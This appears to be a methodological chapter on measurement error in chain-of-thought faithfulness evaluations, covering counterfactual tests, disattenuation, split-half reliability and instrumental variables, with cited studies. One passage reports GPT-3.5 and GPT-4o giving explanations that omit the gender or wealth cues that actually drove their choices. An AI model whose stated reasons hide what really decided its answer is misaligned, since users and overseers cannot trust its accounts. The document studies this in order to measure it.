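Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how a model's faithfulness score changes when the problems it originally got wrong are left out. They used arithmetic problems made of linked operations. After a model had answered a problem, they gave it a version with one intermediate value changed, and counted a pass if it gave the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7 per cent of 1,000 problems overall and on 58.1 per cent of those it had originally answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the two smallest were not statistically significant.

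Correcting for reliability does not remove this gap, because a perfect test would show it too. Random scoring errors make the gap look smaller. If 10 per cent of passes and 10 per cent of failures were recorded wrongly, a true gap of 7.4 points would appear as 5.9. Differences in the number of operations that the researchers could edit accounted for 43 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, so part of that gap probably arose because correct answers came disproportionately from easier problems. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every response when the researcher can calculate the right answer to the edited problem.

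The size of the gap may not carry over to tests that delete reasoning steps. In this experiment, the researchers edited the problem, which made it a new question, but never edited the model's reasoning. A model that is good at arithmetic will tend to get both versions right, so passing is correlated with correctness whether or not the written steps matter.

In a deletion test, the bias can go the other way. The group sizes and average scores that Angdembay and colleagues publish give a mean step-removal score of about 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for wrong ones, and 0.32 overall. A researcher who kept only the correct answers would underestimate how much the models depended on their reasoning across all the problems.

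## Comparing stated reasons with measured effects, and correcting for reliability

Researchers can also test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing one detail of the question, measuring how much the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions that detail. Faithful explanations should mention influential details more often than irrelevant ones. The result is usually a correlation, and noise in either measurement lowers it, so faithful explanations can look unfaithful.

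### The Correlational Counterfactual Test

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and ran each model again. One task asks whether a statement follows from a description ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In one item, a teacher in a museum warns her students to be quiet, and the statement is that she wants them to enjoy the trip. Qwen2.5-72B answered "neutral" with certainty. When "exultantly" was added before "enjoy", it gave "contradiction" a probability of 97 per cent, and its explanation used the added word. In another item, about whether a man was outdoors, adding "greyish" to the description of a building moved the model from 99.8 per cent "neutral" to 93.8 per cent "entailment", but its explanation did not mention the added word.

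An older method, the Counterfactual Test, considers only the insertions that change the model's top answer and counts how often the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model could get a perfect score by copying the whole question into every explanation. The Correlational Counterfactual Test prevents this by using every insertion and correlating whether the explanation mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't) with the change in the answer probabilities. The test measures this change as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and runs from 0 to 1. A model that mentions words regardless of their effect has an expected correlation of zero.

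Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations on every measure. The models ran at temperature zero, which limits sampling noise. However, the software searched each explanation only for the inserted word or its stem, so an explanation that expressed the same idea in other words counted as an omission.

The correlation also depends on how many of the insertions matter. Suppose a share p of them change the answer, and explanations mention a share t of those words and a share f of the others. The overall mention rate is m = pt + (1 − p)f, and the correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is

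(t − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m))]

With t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the correlation is 0.41 if half of the insertions change the answer. On one common-sense task, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen's answer, and at that rate the same t and f would give a correlation of 0.12. The correlation would be lower because so few answers changed, not because of measurement error, so correcting for reliability wouldn't help.

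Siegel and colleagues therefore also asked models for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive. They combined the values of t and f at each length into an AUROC, which doesn't depend on p. Larger models still scored higher, so the trend with size isn't just a result of how rarely the insertions mattered.

### Removing objects from pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that read images. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph, and automatic checks reject edits that change too much or change the wrong area. After these checks, 2,841 pairs of photographs remained for question answering and 2,466 for judging whether a statement fits the picture.

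Eight models answered both by writing a chain of thought first and by answering first and then explaining. Explanations written after the answer had an average correlation of 0.303 on the first task and 0.264 on the second, compared with 0.200 and 0.129 for chains of thought. Their correlation was higher for every model on both tasks. The test measures only whether an explanation identifies what affected the answer, not whether the explanation itself influenced it, which those written afterward could not have done.

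In the study's hand-checked sample of 141 cases, the edit and its description were correct 88 per cent of the time, and the label for whether the explanation mentioned the object was correct 92 per cent of the time. If errors in that label are equally common in both directions and half of the explanations really mention the object, the labelling errors alone would reduce the correlation by 16 per cent.

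In a second check, the editor reproduced each picture without removing anything. For Qwen3.5-9B on 500 pictures, this changed 3.6 per cent of the answers when the model answered first and 8.0 per cent when it reasoned first. Removing an object changed 9.4 and 13.8 per cent, respectively. So when the model reasoned first, more than half of the answers that changed after an object was removed might have changed anyway, and in those cases there is no reason for the explanation to mention the missing object.

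### How noise lowers the correlation

If the errors in the measured effects and mention rates are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the attenuation depends on both reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the effects × reliability of the mentions)

We can roughly estimate how much noise contributed to the lower scores for chain of thought. We score each case as 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and we treat the changes caused by reproducing the picture as noise. The variance of such a yes/no measure is the rate of changes multiplied by one minus that rate. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reliability of the effects is then about 0.59 when the model answers first and 0.38 when it reasons first. This drop in reliability would reduce the model's answer-first correlation on this task from 0.203 to about 0.16. The observed correlation for chain of thought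 was 0.090, so noise in the effects probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

Even with perfect measurement, a faithful model's correlation would be below 1, because mentions are recorded as yes or no while effects vary in size. If the effects are normally distributed and the explanation mentions exactly the larger half, the correlation is 0.80.

### "Walk the Talk"

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares effects and explanations for whole ideas instead of single words. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender. The share choosing the younger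 candidate fell by 44 percentage points, nearly seven standard errors, which is too much for sampling noise to explain.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrote the question with one concept removed or changed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the change. The concept's explanation-implied effect is how often the explanations present it as a reason for the answer. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across its concepts.

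The table shows the average scores with 90 per cent credible intervals. Each set had 30 questions.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain.

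A score for a single question is even less certain. One social-bias question had only three concepts, and two unrelated sets of three normally distributed numbers will have a correlation above 0.71 or below -0.71 half the time. The measured effects are also noisy. With three possible answers and 50 responses to each version, a concept that made no difference would still have an average divergence of about 0.04 if the researchers calculated it directly from the answers.

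Matton and colleagues reduce this noise with a Bayesian hierarchical model. It assumes that concepts of the same type, such as social identity, tend to have effects of similar size within a dataset, so it pulls unusual estimates towards the typical size. A similar model pulls each question's faithfulness score towards the average.

The three-concept question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. For GPT-4o, the published effects and mention rates have an ordinary correlation of −0.50, while the hierarchical model estimates −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so an ordinary correlation would depend on differences too small to appear at two decimal places. The hierarchical model gives Claude a score of 0.45, based largely on Claude's behaviour on other questions.

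Pooling makes the individual scores less erratic, but it doesn't fully remove attenuation. Estimates pulled towards a typical value are closer to the true effects on average, but the error that remains keeps their correlation with the mentions too low. As with Berkson error, the slope in the original units can be correct, but Matton and colleagues standardise both quantities within each question, which turns the slope into a correlation. Unless the second model also allows for the remaining error in the effects, averaging over many questions will make the estimated correlation precise but leave it too low.

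Some of the findings don't depend on the correlation. In the bake-sale question, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o, more than 20 times that of any other concept, but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. When the researchers removed the wealth information, the model often chose the man who had asked for help instead of saying the answer was undetermined. They suggest that safety training makes the model avoid a choice when social identity is involved, although its explanations mention only the ambiguity of the question.

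### Estimating reliability

To correct a correlation, a researcher needs to know the reliability of both measurements. Suppose they have estimated the effects of 100 concepts from 20 rollouts per arm. They can randomly split each arm's rollouts into two sets of 10, estimate every effect from each set, and correlate the two sets of estimates. Both sets of estimates reflect the same true effects but have independent errors, so this correlation estimates the reliability of a measurement based on 10 rollouts per arm.

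The full measurement uses 20 rollouts and is more reliable. Averaging K equally noisy measurements divides the noise variance by K and leaves the true variance alone. If one measurement has reliability R, the average therefore has reliability

KR / (1 + (K − 1)R)

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set of rollouts from the correlation between its two halves. If the effects measured in the two halves have a correlation of 0.33, the reliability with all 20 rollouts per arm is (2 × 0.33)/(1 + 0.33), or 0.5. If the mention rates from two halves of the explanations have a correlation of 0.67, their full reliability is 0.8. By the same formula, raising the reliability of the effects from 0.5 to 0.8 would take four times as many rollouts, or 80 per arm.

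A researcher who knows the standard error of each estimate doesn't need to split the data. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance to estimate the true variance. In the earlier example of reasoning steps with 10 rollouts per arm, subtracting 0.05 from an observed variance of 0.06 would recover the true variance of 0.01.

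Schultzberg uses this method to ask whether changes that score well in automated tests of an AI product also improve results with real users. In a worked example, the test effects have a reliability of 0.8 and the user effects a reliability of 0.5. Noise would then make a true correlation of 0.77 appear as 0.49. A weak relationship can also be real. In 183 experiments from an archive kept by the media site Upworthy, the link between test effects and user effects remained weak even though both were measured precisely.

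Like repeated scoring, a split-half estimate misses any error that recurs, such as a bad edit that both halves share. Using a different edit in each half would expose that error. Prompt wording can matter as much as sampling. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, varied the instructions, the order of the answer options and the number of solved examples for 15 models. For every model, question difficulty measured with a single version of the prompt had a reliability of at most 0.65. Their scoring was deterministic, so repeating the same prompt would have given identical results and made the reliability look perfect.

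### Correcting the correlation

Suppose the effects and mention rates in this example have an observed correlation of 0.30. Dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities gives

0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.63 = 0.47

This is the disattenuated correlation. Using the half-sample figures of 0.33 and 0.67 without the Spearman–Brown step would give 0.64, which is too high.

The correction increases the uncertainty as well as the estimate. With 100 concepts, the 95 per cent interval for the observed correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.47. Even if the reliabilities are known exactly, dividing both ends by 0.63 widens the interval, which then runs from 0.17 to 0.74. The correction does not strengthen the evidence that the correlation is above zero.

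The same formula shows how unreliable the measures would have to be for noise alone to explain a low correlation. For a true correlation of 1 to appear as 0.30, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be 0.09, for example 0.3 for each. If split-half estimates of reliability are much higher, noise that differs between the halves can't fully explain the low correlation.

### When the correction fails

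Researchers have to estimate reliabilities from limited data, and dividing by an estimate close to zero can produce absurd results. Li and Ni show this with two measures of how hard a photograph is for an image classifier to learn: the size of the classifier's errors early in training, and how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training. Both change with the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training.

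Li and Ni trained the classifier with two seeds on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and correlated the two measures across the roughly 500 photographs in each class. The textbook correction gave a correlation above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

The reliability estimate compares the variation among repeated measurements of the same photograph with the variation among the averages for different photographs. If the first happens to be larger, the estimate is negative, although true reliability can't be. The lowest estimate was −0.06. Very small positive estimates are just as harmful, because dividing by them greatly inflates the corrected correlation.

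Li and Ni prove that these cases make the mean squared error of the textbook correction infinite. The squared result is inversely proportional to each estimated reliability. Near zero, an estimated reliability between 0.01 and 0.02 is about ten times as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.002, but the lower range makes the squared result about ten times as large. Both ranges therefore add about the same amount to the average squared result. Each further tenfold step toward zero adds about that amount again, so the total grows without limit.

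Using separate runs for the correlation and for the reliabilities doesn't prevent near-zero reliability estimates from producing impossible corrected correlations. Cutting impossible values back to 1 doesn't help much either. In simulations with 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, doing so gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for no correction at all. The problem matters mainly when there are few items and reliability is low, because near-zero estimates quickly become rare as the number of items grows.

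Li and Ni propose a more cautious rule. They first test whether each reliability is significantly above zero at the 10 per cent level. If either fails, they report the uncorrected correlation and state that they declined to correct it. If both pass, they divide by upper confidence limits for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes undercorrection more likely than overcorrection. With 50 items and three runs of each, the rule can multiply a correlation by at most 2.12.

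They tested the rule in simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for both measurements. With 50 items, the rule made no correction 87 per cent of the time, and its mean squared error was 0.12, the same as for the uncorrected correlation. With 500 items, it made no correction in only 12 per cent of cases, and its error was 0.048, compared with 0.105 for the uncorrected correlation. Almost all of that 0.105 comes from attenuation. The expected correlation is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, which is 0.32 too low, and 0.32 squared is 0.102.

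The rule isn't always the best choice. When the true correlation was 0.8 and there were 50 items, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a method that uses simulation to set a minimum value for the reliabilities. When the rule results in no correction, the reported correlation is also still attenuated. If this happens in a test of explanations with 50 questions, a low correlation isn't good evidence that the explanations are unfaithful.

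### Errors shared within one run

Disattenuation assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. When both measurements come from the same run, they often aren't. If the errors have a correlation of c, the observed correlation becomes

true correlation × √(R₁R₂) + c × √[(1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. In the worked example, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, an error correlation of 0.3 would contribute 0.095 of the observed 0.30. The true correlation would be 0.32, but the textbook correction would still give 0.47.

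In CIFAR-100, errors in the two difficulty measures were correlated at 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run. Li and Ni found in a simulation that an error correlation of 0.3 raised the result by 0.15. So they took each measure from a different run and used two further runs to estimate the reliabilities. With all 50,000 photographs, the observed correlation was 0.64 and the corrected correlation was 0.88. Other ways of assigning the runs gave corrected values from 0.89 to 0.98.

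Tests of explanations can have the same problem. In some runs, a model might dwell on a candidate's gender, which could change its answer and lead it to mention gender. If the researcher estimates the effect and the mention rate from the same runs, these chance variations will make the explanations look more faithful than they usually are. Estimating the effect from one set of runs and the mention rate from another would avoid this.

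### Differences between societies

The correction is also useful when the noisy measurement comes from people. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested whether models respond enough to the name of a society. It used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing or flirting, would be in each of 10 situations. Four models predicted the average rating in each society.

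Across societies, the standard deviation of the predictions was on average only 43 to 49 per cent of that of the survey averages, depending on the model. The typical survey average came from only 54 people, and sampling error makes such averages more spread out than the true norms. Even a model that predicted the true norms exactly would therefore appear to understate the differences between societies.

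Eriksson and colleagues split the respondents in each society into two halves and calculated the averages separately. The covariance between the halves estimates the true variance, because their sampling errors are unrelated. After this correction, the models' predictions varied 47 to 54 per cent as much as the true norms. These figures imply that sampling error made up about a sixth of the variance in the survey averages. Sampling error would have to make up about three-quarters of that variance to explain the whole shortfall in variation for even the best-performing model. Random variation in the models' answers would make the predictions look more varied, so it can't explain the shortfall either.

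They also correlated each model's predictions with the survey averages across societies. The four models' average correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. They then estimated the survey's reliability from the two halves of respondents and the predictions' reliability from repeated calls, adjusting both with the Spearman–Brown formula. Correcting each scenario's correlation for attenuation raised the averages only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

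This procedure would not remove errors common to both halves. The respondents weren't representative of their societies, and on average 70 per cent of them were students. But asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. Asking in the language of the local survey made more difference. It removed between 22 and 69 per cent of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, so some of the shortfall reflects how the researchers asked.

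### Correlations between human traits

Other studies find the opposite, that models exaggerate how closely people's traits go together. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 people in China to a 20-item personality questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to nine others, on subjects such as stress and anxiety. They then regressed the correlations between traits in the models' predictions on those in the real answers. Gemini 2.5 had a slope of 1.42, so its correlations were about 42 per cent too strong. The other models all had slopes above 1 as well.

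People sometimes answer questionnaires carelessly, which weakens the correlations between their scores. Liu and colleagues measured this noise with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well answers to different items on the same scale agree. Alpha averaged 0.75 for people and 0.87 for the models' predictions. When they corrected the human correlations for this noise (disattenuation), the slopes for all the models fell to around 1. Using the average human alpha gives a similar result. If both scales have a reliability of 0.75, the true correlation is the observed one divided by 0.75, and a slope of 1.42 becomes 1.07.

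This correction treats the predictions as free of noise. If an alpha of 0.87 means they contain some, correcting both sides would bring the slope back up to about 1.22. Whether a model's answers have measurement error as a person's do is debatable, and which correction to use depends on what the model is supposed to predict. It should show the stronger correlations if it reproduces people's underlying traits, but not if it reproduces their actual answers, including careless ones.

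Exaggerated correlations can also arise without any noise in the human data. A model that predicts everything from the same 20 answers leaves out whatever is unique to each of the other traits. In the extreme case, if it predicted anxiety and stress from a single score, the two predictions would be perfectly correlated even if anxiety and stress were only loosely related in people. Liu and colleagues also tested an ordinary linear regression, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as they added random noise to its predictions. They take this as support for the idea that language models filter out noise. But the regression's slope was high before they added any noise, which shows that a simple statistical formula can exaggerate the correlations just as much.

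Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used each of seven questionnaires in turn as the model's input, with data from 272 students in Taiwan. The smallest models understated the correlations, while those with at least 7 billion parameters generally exaggerated them. Correcting the human correlations between whole questionnaires for unreliability reduced the larger models' slopes only to between 1.19 and 1.39. Hsu and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the earlier study's because they used several questionnaires as inputs instead of one.

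Dividing the questionnaires into 16 narrower scales changed the result. The table shows the average corrected slope for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Scales included | Number of scales | Average corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| All narrow scales | 16 | 0.79 |
| Alpha of at least 0.60 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Alpha of at least 0.70 | 9 | 0.94 |
| Alpha of at least 0.80 | 5 | 1.30 |
| Whole questionnaires | 7 | 1.26 |

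So the same models seem to understate the correlations by 21 per cent or exaggerate them by 30 per cent, depending on which scales the researcher keeps.

Much of the instability comes from a short personality questionnaire that measures each trait with only two items. Four of its five scales had an alpha between 0.30 and 0.60. If one scale has an alpha of 0.30 and another has an alpha of 0.60, a correlation of 0.25 between them becomes 0.59 after correction, and any correlation above 0.42 becomes larger than 1. Hsu and colleagues capped such values at 1, but the corrected human correlations were probably still too strong, which makes the models appear to understate them.

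Hsu and colleagues prefer the results from the more reliable scales and the whole questionnaires. But raising the reliability cutoff also changes which traits are compared, and the five most reliable scales form only 10 pairs. A low alpha on two items also doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are noisy. An alpha of 0.30 implies a correlation of only about 0.18 between the items, which could arise because they cover different parts of a broad trait. Retesting the same people after a few weeks would be a better way to estimate the reliability of such short scales.

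## Instrumental variables and validation data

Disattenuation corrects a correlation, but estimating how much weight a model gives to evidence requires a slope. Researchers can often recover the slope by using a second measure of the same evidence as an instrumental variable, or instrument. The second measure can be as noisy as the first, as long as the two sets of errors are unrelated.

### The estimator

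Let the two measures be W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂, and let Y = bX + e as before. The instrumental-variable estimate is

cov(W₂, Y) / cov(W₂, W₁) = b × var(X) / var(X) = b

The noise drops out of the numerator, as in ordinary regression, because U₂ is unrelated to X and e. It also drops out of the denominator, because the two measures have only X in common. In ordinary regression, the denominator is the variance of W₁, which includes the noise. In the earlier worked example, with a true variance of 3 and a noise variance of 2, the ordinary slope was 0.6, while the instrumental-variable estimate is 3/3, or 1.

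Statistical software usually reaches the same result in two stages. It first predicts W₁ from W₂, then regresses the answer on these predictions. In the example, a second rating 5 units above the mean predicts a first rating 3 units above the mean. The true strength of items with that second rating also averages 3 units above the mean, so a model that weights evidence correctly moves its answers by 3 units on average, and the slope is 1. The remaining errors in the predictions are Berkson errors, which don't flatten a slope.

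Averaging the two measures would help less, because it would halve the noise variance to 1 and raise the ordinary slope only to 0.75. A researcher would need 13 independent ratings of every item to bring the slope within 5 per cent of its true value.

The instrument doesn't have to be on the right scale, but the proxy does. If the second rater, whose scores are the instrument, records half the true strength, the numerator and denominator both halve and the estimate is still 1. If the first rater, whose scores are the proxy, does so, only the denominator halves and the estimate is 2. An instrument corrects for random noise in the proxy, but not for compression or exaggeration.

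### Two ratings from one judge

If the errors in the two measures have a covariance of 1, the denominator becomes 3 + 1 and the estimate is only 0.75. If the two measures make identical errors, the estimate is 0.6 again and the second measure has not reduced the bias. Shared errors also raise the correlation between the two measures, from 0.6 to 0.8 when the error covariance is 1, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a sign that the ratings are good.

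Ratings from two prompts to the same model judge are therefore poor instruments for each other. Changing the prompt may remove errors caused by its wording, but not those caused by the judge misreading the text. Ivey, Field and Xiao (*What Makes a Good Response?*, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate what people said in research interviews and examined the 40 cases where it differed most from human raters. In 10 of them, the person had given a short reply such as "mm-hmm", which the model tended to rate lower than people did. In 19, the person had used language specific to their culture or job, such as an abbreviation used by Marines. If the model doesn't understand an abbreviation, a different prompt probably won't fix that.

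Economists who repeat a measurement on people try to design the study so that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Healy lists three precautions in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*: using different numbers in the two versions, using different response scales, and placing the versions in different parts of the study. For ratings of evidence, the nearest equivalent is to get one rating from a person and one from a model, or to use models from different developers. Even then, two models trained on similar text may both overrate documents that contain precise figures.

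A third measure allows a partial check. Suppose one model judge produces W₁ and W₂, whose errors have a covariance of 1, and a person produces W₃, whose errors are independent of the judge's. Using W₂ as the instrument for W₁ gives an estimate of 0.75, and using W₃ gives 1. The difference means that at least one instrument is faulty. Two faulty instruments can produce the same estimate, so matching estimates would be weaker evidence that both are valid.

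### Duplicate measures in economics experiments

Gillen and colleagues gave Caltech students pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, students chose between sure amounts of money and a bet on the colour of a ball, once with 20 balls and once with 30 balls and a larger prize. Either task can serve as the instrument for the other, and the result can depend on which is used. The estimated relationship between this measure of risk attitudes and a choice among lotteries was 0.44 with one task as the instrument and 0.37 with the other.

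Gillen and colleagues use both estimates in a method they call obviously related instrumental variables. They stack two copies of the data, swap the roles of the duplicate measures in the second copy, and fit one regression, which in effect averages the two estimates. Because each student appears twice, the standard errors have to be clustered by student.

The table shows how it changed some of the correlations in their replications of earlier experiments.

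| Pair of measures | Uncorrected correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Investment task and choice among lotteries | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Self-rated willingness to take risks and bets on coloured balls | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Ambiguity aversion and dislike of compound lotteries | 0.44 | 0.85 |

Earlier researchers had found only weak correlations between measures of risk attitudes. Noise explains much of why the correlation is weak for the first pair but little of why it is weak for the second, so some of these tasks probably measure different things.

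The third pair is ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones, and attitude toward compound lotteries, whose odds are themselves drawn at random. Researchers had treated these traits as distinct, but the 95 per cent interval for their corrected correlation runs from 0.68 to 1.02. Because that interval includes 1, the two traits could be the same.

However, the corrected figure may be too high. Gillen and colleagues calculate each trait by subtracting a student's valuation of a bet with known odds from their valuation of an ambiguous or compound bet, so an error in the known-odds valuation enters both traits. Half of the pairings in their stacked regression appear to compare differences that share such an error. The valuations of ambiguous and compound bets also had a corrected correlation of 0.85 before the subtraction, but both partly reflect the student's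 general attitude to risk.

Instruments also changed the result on gender and competition. Men chose to be paid by tournament 40 per cent of the time and women 21 per cent, a gap of 19 percentage points. Controlling for performance, expected rank and one pair of measures of risk attitudes and overconfidence reduced the gap to 11 points. Using a different pair reduced it to 5. In the 2019 version of the paper, according to Healy, the gap fell to 0.6 points when a duplicate measure of each control was used as its instrument.

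Gender in this experiment corresponds to prior knowledge in context-use tests. In the earlier example of a model that relied entirely on its document, noise in the document rating produced a false weight of 0.31 on the prior. Using an independent second rating of the document as an instrument would return the estimated weights to 1 for the document and 0 for the prior.

### Second measurements of a language model

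An instrument can also correct for noise in a measured prior. Take the Martingale score, the slope of a model's belief updates on its priors. Suppose the model is entrenched, so that each extra unit of prior log-odds adds 0.3 to its next update. If the true priors have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 2, the ordinary slope is

(0.3 × 3 − 2) / 5 = −0.22

The model underweights new data but appears to overreact to it. The −2 comes from noise that the update and the measured prior share. Using a second, independent measurement of the prior as the instrument gives an estimate of (0.3 × 3)/3, or 0.3, because the first measurement's error, though still in the update, is uncorrelated with the second measurement.

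Suppose a researcher samples 100 answers to the question without showing the model the evidence. The researcher can estimate the prior from 50 of them and use the other 50 as the instrument. The two halves have independent sampling errors, although they share any effect of the question's wording. If the researcher instead reads probabilities directly from the model, repeating the prompt returns the same errors, so the second measurement requires asking the question in a different way.

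The same split works for step tests. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether sentences with larger estimated effects on the answer also have larger effects on some other outcome. In the earlier example with 10 rollouts per arm, the estimated effects had a reliability of 0.17, so the ordinary slope would be about a sixth of its true size. The researcher could remove the shrinkage caused by sampling noise by estimating each effect again from 10 new rollouts per arm and using the new estimates as an instrument.

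### Randomly assigned evidence strength

A researcher can also create an instrument by randomizing the target strength of the evidence. Suppose one language model writes texts with a target of 1 or 3 in log-odds, chosen at random, and a judge then rates each text. The texts' actual strengths average 1.2 and 2.2. If a tested model weights evidence correctly, its log-odds will move by those amounts on average. Regressing its answers on the targets gives a slope of (2.2 − 1.2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, which looks like underweighting.

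The researcher can instead use the target as an instrument for the rating. With two targets, the estimate is the difference in average answers divided by the difference in average ratings, here 1.0/1.0, or 1. Random errors in the ratings average out within each group, and the coin toss makes the target unrelated to the topic and to the model's prior.

The same calculation can correct for failed edits in a knowledge-conflict test. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the edits fail, a model that always follows its passage gives the new answer 80 per cent of the time. If it never gives the new answer when an edit fails, dividing that 80 per cent by 0.8, the share of edits that worked, gives 100 per cent. The researcher needs an accurate figure for this share, but doesn't need to know which edits worked.

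Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the target affects the answer only through the strength of the evidence. Texts with the higher target may also be longer, sound more confident or name the favoured answer more often. If naming the answer adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the strong group regardless of the evidence, the estimate for a model that weights evidence correctly rises from 1 to 1.5. A model that ignored the evidence and repeated the named answer would get an estimate of 0.5. Errors in the ratings can lower the estimate. If the judge overrates the confident texts by 0.5, the difference in ratings rises from 1 to 1.5, and the estimate for a model that weights evidence correctly falls to 0.67.

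Such side effects bias the estimate most when the target barely changes the true strength of the evidence. If the two groups of texts differed in true strength by only 0.2, the same extra 0.5 from naming the answer would produce an estimate of 3.5.

The researcher can include placebo texts, which have the style of strong evidence but concern something irrelevant. If these also change the answers, the target is affecting them through style as well as through the strength of the evidence. The researcher should also keep every text, since dropping those that the judge rates as off target would undo the randomisation. The safest design keeps the wording fixed and changes only a number, such as the accuracy of a medical test, but then the researcher usually knows the strength of the evidence exactly and doesn't need an instrument.

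### FACT-E

A random change to a text can be informative without being an instrument. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, propose a score for the quality of a chain of thought and describe the errors they inject as an instrumental variable. The score is meant to assess whether later steps follow from earlier ones, which is difficult because model judges tend to approve of their own reasoning.

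The method splits a chain of thought in two and keeps the first part. A model writes a new second part with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction. A judge chooses between the original and the flawed version. The faithfulness score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the original, averaged over split points and types of flaw.

A valid instrument affects the outcome only through the variable under study, which here is the logical link between the two parts. Sun and colleagues say that the injected flaws influence both the reasoning and the judge's evaluation. In their example, the original reasoning finds that a triangle's side is √51, while the flawed version misapplies the sine formula and gets 10. A judge that ignores how the steps connect could still prefer the original because it detects the misapplied formula.

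FACT-E also does not compute an instrumental-variable estimate. That would require dividing the change in the judge's verdict by the change in the strength of the logical link, which FACT-E does not measure separately. By the usual definition, the injected flaws are therefore a controlled intervention and not an instrument.

The comparison still has an advantage because the same model writes both versions from the same opening, so a judge's general preference for its own style should affect both and largely cancel out. Using the full score to choose among several chains of thought raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 78.7 to 86.6 per cent. But Qwen3's accuracy was 92.9 per cent with the score and 93.2 without. The full score also includes the judge's confidence that the reasoning leads to the right answer, so better accuracy doesn't establish that the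 faithfulness part works.

### Hand-checked samples

If no independent second measure is available, the researcher can check a sample of the proxies by hand. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that anyone who uses model-generated labels to estimate a relationship needs such a validation sample. In their examples from finance and politics, changing the model or the prompt altered the size, sign and statistical significance of the estimates, and no one could tell which estimates were right without hand-checked labels.

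Ivey and colleagues tested whether interview responses that make sense out of context contribute more to a study's findings. The standardised coefficient was 0.057 when Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the ratings and −0.039 when GPT-5.4 did so with one of three prompts, and both were statistically significant. The coefficient for relevance to the research question, their main result, was much more stable, at between 0.49 and 0.54 in every version.

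Even a very accurate classifier can give misleading confidence intervals. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) simulated 25,000 observations in which a yes/no label had a true effect of 2 and software got 1.2 per cent of the labels wrong. The usual 95 per cent interval contained the true effect only about 5 per cent of the time. If the errors were equally common for both labels, they would lower the estimate only to about 1.95. But with so many observations the standard error is about 0.014, so the estimate would typically be 3.5 standard errors too low.

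Battaglia and colleagues then suppose that people have checked 1,000 of the labels. They use the checked labels to estimate how often the software wrongly assigns a "yes", calculate the bias this causes, and subtract it. The corrected intervals contained the true effect close to 95 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, they were also about a third as wide as intervals based on the 1,000 checked cases alone.

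Some earlier methods instead use the checked cases to predict the true label from the software's label, then put the predictions into the full regression, as in the two-stage procedure above. In the simulation, their intervals contained the true effect too rarely because the methods understate the uncertainty from estimating the first stage on only 1,000 of the 25,000 cases.
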